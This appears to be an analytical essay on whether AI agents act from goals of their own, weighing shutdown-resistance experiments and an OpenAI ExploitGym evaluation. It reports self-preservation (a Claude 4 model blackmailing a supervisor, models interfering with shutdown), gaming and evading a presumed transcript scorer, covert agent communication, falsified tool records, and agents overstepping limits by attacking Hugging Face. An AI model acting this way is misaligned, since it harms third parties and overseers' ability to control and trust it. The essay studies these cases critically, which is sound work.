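Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, compared several pressures by giving ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In two of the jobs, the shortcut kept a machine or a training run going past its scheduled end. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked, and in 37 when the researchers blocked that procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding an existential threat lowered the rate by half a percentage point.

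Models also used a permitted shortcut less often when it no longer helped with the job. This means they were responding to what the shortcut achieved, which habit alone would not explain. Most of the jobs had nothing to do with shutdown, so the study provides more evidence about task pressure in general than about survival.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which a Claude 4 model read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that models in this set of experiments sometimes reasoned about the good of the organisation instead of their own interest, and that the scenario left them only a harmful way to protect their goal. It concludes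 that such studies can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

### The verdict on resisting shutdown

Palisade's users wanted answers to maths problems, and the models interfered with the shutdown so that they could supply them. The users did not want this interference, but the prompt in the first version of the experiment did not forbid it. The tool explanation fits this case about as well as it fits the programmer's edited test when the user has asked only for passing tests.

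The results for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini can be explained without assuming the models had goals of their own. Grok 4 is a better candidate for having one, because it resisted in two runs out of three even though the prompt told it to let the shutdown interrupt its work. But it may have been putting one of the user's instructions above another. DeepMind did not test Grok 4. If Grok 4 also resisted a shutdown that arrived after it had submitted its answers, an attempt to finish the task could no longer explain its resistance.

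None of these experiments provides good evidence of an appetite. If the models had a need to stay on, it should have persisted once the maths was over, and the threat of a wipe should have strengthened it. DeepMind's evidence about the models' reasons is fairly good, although it came from written reasoning rather than probes. Gemini wrote that it wanted to finish its task, and the resistance stopped when the researchers removed the conflict with the task.

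### What OpenAI's agents wanted and believed

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because nobody designed it as an experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit known software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

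OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Under the instructions, each agent could use only one specified flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

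Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. They didn't simply submit them, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

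An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, often assigning several to the same agent. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as seeking to help other agents.

### Why a false belief calls for an intentional explanation

The agents had an easy cheat that would have worked, but they chose a far more difficult one. The facts of their situation alone do little to explain this choice. A history of reward might explain why a model looks for tricks when an honest solution fails, but not why these agents rejected the easy trick. They rejected it because they wanted to pass and believed it would get them disqualified.

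Davidson thought that this pair of states made up a reason, and the explanation has to include the belief because it was false. When a belief is true, an observer can often mention the fact instead, for instance by saying that a rat went left because the cheese was on the left. Here, there was no transcript check to mention. The agents acted reasonably on a false belief, like the person who runs out of the house because of burnt toast.

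The agents' precautions are evidence for the belief, in addition to what they wrote about their reasons. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen the flag for its own task, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. These precautions would be pointless unless the agents thought that somebody would read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents planning to falsify their written reasoning for the scorer and found none, which makes it somewhat less likely that the reasoning was a performance.

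One coordinating agent also showed the behavior that a devaluation test is designed to detect. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets and assigned other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, whereas an agent acting from habit would have carried on. This is a single example that nobody set up as a test, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

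None of this shows that the agents had an appetite for passing. A chess program with a wrong record of the board will defend against threats that aren't there, and we can predict its moves only if we know what its record contains. Arghal and colleagues' maze model made wrong moves that were often correct according to its own inaccurate map. A false belief shows that a system acts on how it represents the world, but not whether the outcome attracts the system or who gave it the goal.

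The marks of an appetite are mostly absent or impossible to check. The agents worked for days without further prompting, but OpenAI had given them a task and a large budget. Nobody could see whether success would have satisfied them, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Many runs also stopped at the same time on July 12th, probably because an outside process killed them. Agents that thought they were poisoned changed what they worked on, and some began to take risks for others, but this followed a change in their chance of passing rather than in how much they needed to pass.

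### Agents that risked their own task

The agents were given the goal of getting a pass, so pursuing it is little reason to credit them with a goal of their own. Their help for one another is better evidence. Other agents requested this help, but it was not part of the task OpenAI set, as one agent noted in its reasoning. Many agents shared discoveries that could no longer benefit them, and some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or ruin their chance of completing the task.

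The agents often gave up less than it appears. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and told poisoned ones that they had no score to lose. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another planned a risky experiment but called it off after estimating that it would endanger its own task for little gain. So the agents seem to have weighed the group's interests against their own tasks, and sometimes put their own tasks first.

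The volunteers are also relevant to the shutdown debate. One agent told another to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the second agent agreed. Models with a strong drive to keep running should have been hard to recruit for this. When agents did hesitate, their recorded worries were mostly about wasting their budget or failing their task. An agent surrounded by copies of itself does have less to lose by stopping, but if that explains why agents volunteered, the drive would be to preserve something other than the running instance.

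The agents may have helped because they were trained to cooperate. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. If so, the agents may have carried the cooperation their developers wanted into a situation where no person wanted it, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting keys. Alternatively, they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions, or played members of a team because the message board read like a team's.

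Wijk and colleagues could not decide between these explanations because the causes in training were outside the scope of their investigation. The verdict on this part of the behaviour stays open until someone examines the training records and runs the same model in new settings. For example, a stranger's agent could ask the model for help that would lower the model's score, with no team, no assignment and no prospect of a favour in return. If the model still helped, obedience and self-interest would explain little, and it would be plausible that the model had its own goal of helping other agents.

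Repeating the evaluation with a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible would also be useful. In a follow-up to the computing jobs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave two Gemini models an approved way to report that the official procedure was blocked. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 18 runs, down from 13. Cheating that stops once an agent has an honest alternative is easier to explain by the agent's assignment than cheating that continues.

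### How far to trust the reconstruction

The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, far too little time to read the transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to find and summarise the important passages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The summarising agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make the motives look more reasonable and the cooperation more impressive than they were. The investigators had no time to check the motive labels closely, so the count of 97 out of 100 is a rough indication.

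The investigation had other limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the published account, although the investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. The investigators could not question the unreleased model and did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

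These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The agents' false belief shows up in their messages, precautions and projects as well as their reasoning, and a biased summary is unlikely to have produced all of that. Conclusions about how much the agents cared about helping one another depend more on quotations that an AI model selected.

### Testing the public explanations

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) collected some experts' reactions eleven days after the attack began, before the investigators had published anything. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He added that its way out had been to cheat.

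Woodward was right about where the goal came from. OpenAI set the agents a test, and most of what they did was an attempt to pass it. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit a target through a specified flaw, not to attack another company. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One justified continuing by reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Woodward's description also omits that agents helped one another even though this set back their own tasks.

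Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious goals of its own. He told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another firm was plainly not an acceptable method. His reading fits the later findings better because it separates the goal from the means. In their written reasoning, the agents showed little interest in harming Hugging Face. By Ward and colleagues' test, the harm was probably a side effect, since the agents would have had much less reason to attack if they could have learned about the scorer without doing so.

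On a stronger version of Woodward's view, the agents had no ends at all, and everything they did reflects human decisions. Margaryan and Rehak wrote before the attack, but their arguments tend to support this version. Human decisions do explain a great deal. People chose the benchmark, launched the agents together, gave some of them enough budget to run for days and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Without those choices, the attack might not have happened.

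But those decisions don't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face instead of submitting the flags they had. No one at OpenAI decided that the agents should believe there was a transcript check, and an observer who knew every human decision but not that belief would have expected them to submit. Defenders of the tool thesis can say that the agents' final goal was still OpenAI's, and they may well be right about the attempt to pass the test. But to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass it, they need to mention what the agents believed.

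Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as having a general inclination to help their peers. This is a stronger claim than Hobbhahn's, but weaker than saying the agents have appetites. It accurately describes what many agents did during those days. We can't tell from the transcripts alone whether the inclination belongs to the trained model or appeared only among agents that had found a crowded message board, because nearly all the agents came from one model and met on one board.

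### Who answers for the attack

Explaining the attack by the agents' beliefs does not excuse OpenAI, any more than a dog's reasons for killing hens excuse its owner. OpenAI built the agents and ran them in an environment from which they could reach the internet. Woodward, who denied that the agents had run amok, still called letting them get that far "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

Stephen Casper of Harvard University criticised OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said after the attack that it had added a system that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions, and Casper thought such oversight should already have been standard. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, defended the testing as normal practice. He thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world, but admitted he did not know the details of the set-up.

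The most serious evidence is what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to its later presentation, its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. On July 4th, agents caused an outage in an internal system, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, made changes and approved a restart on July 7th. The new message board appeared the following day, and the main attack came on July 11th. OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would again find ways to communicate, even if it did not foresee an attack on another company.

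ExploitGym's developers bear a smaller share of the responsibility, for creating tasks that were impossible. They did not do this on purpose, and it can be hard to tell whether a given flaw is exploitable. A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have restarted the evaluation after that week's events. It would not need to decide what the agents wanted before considering OpenAI's responsibility.
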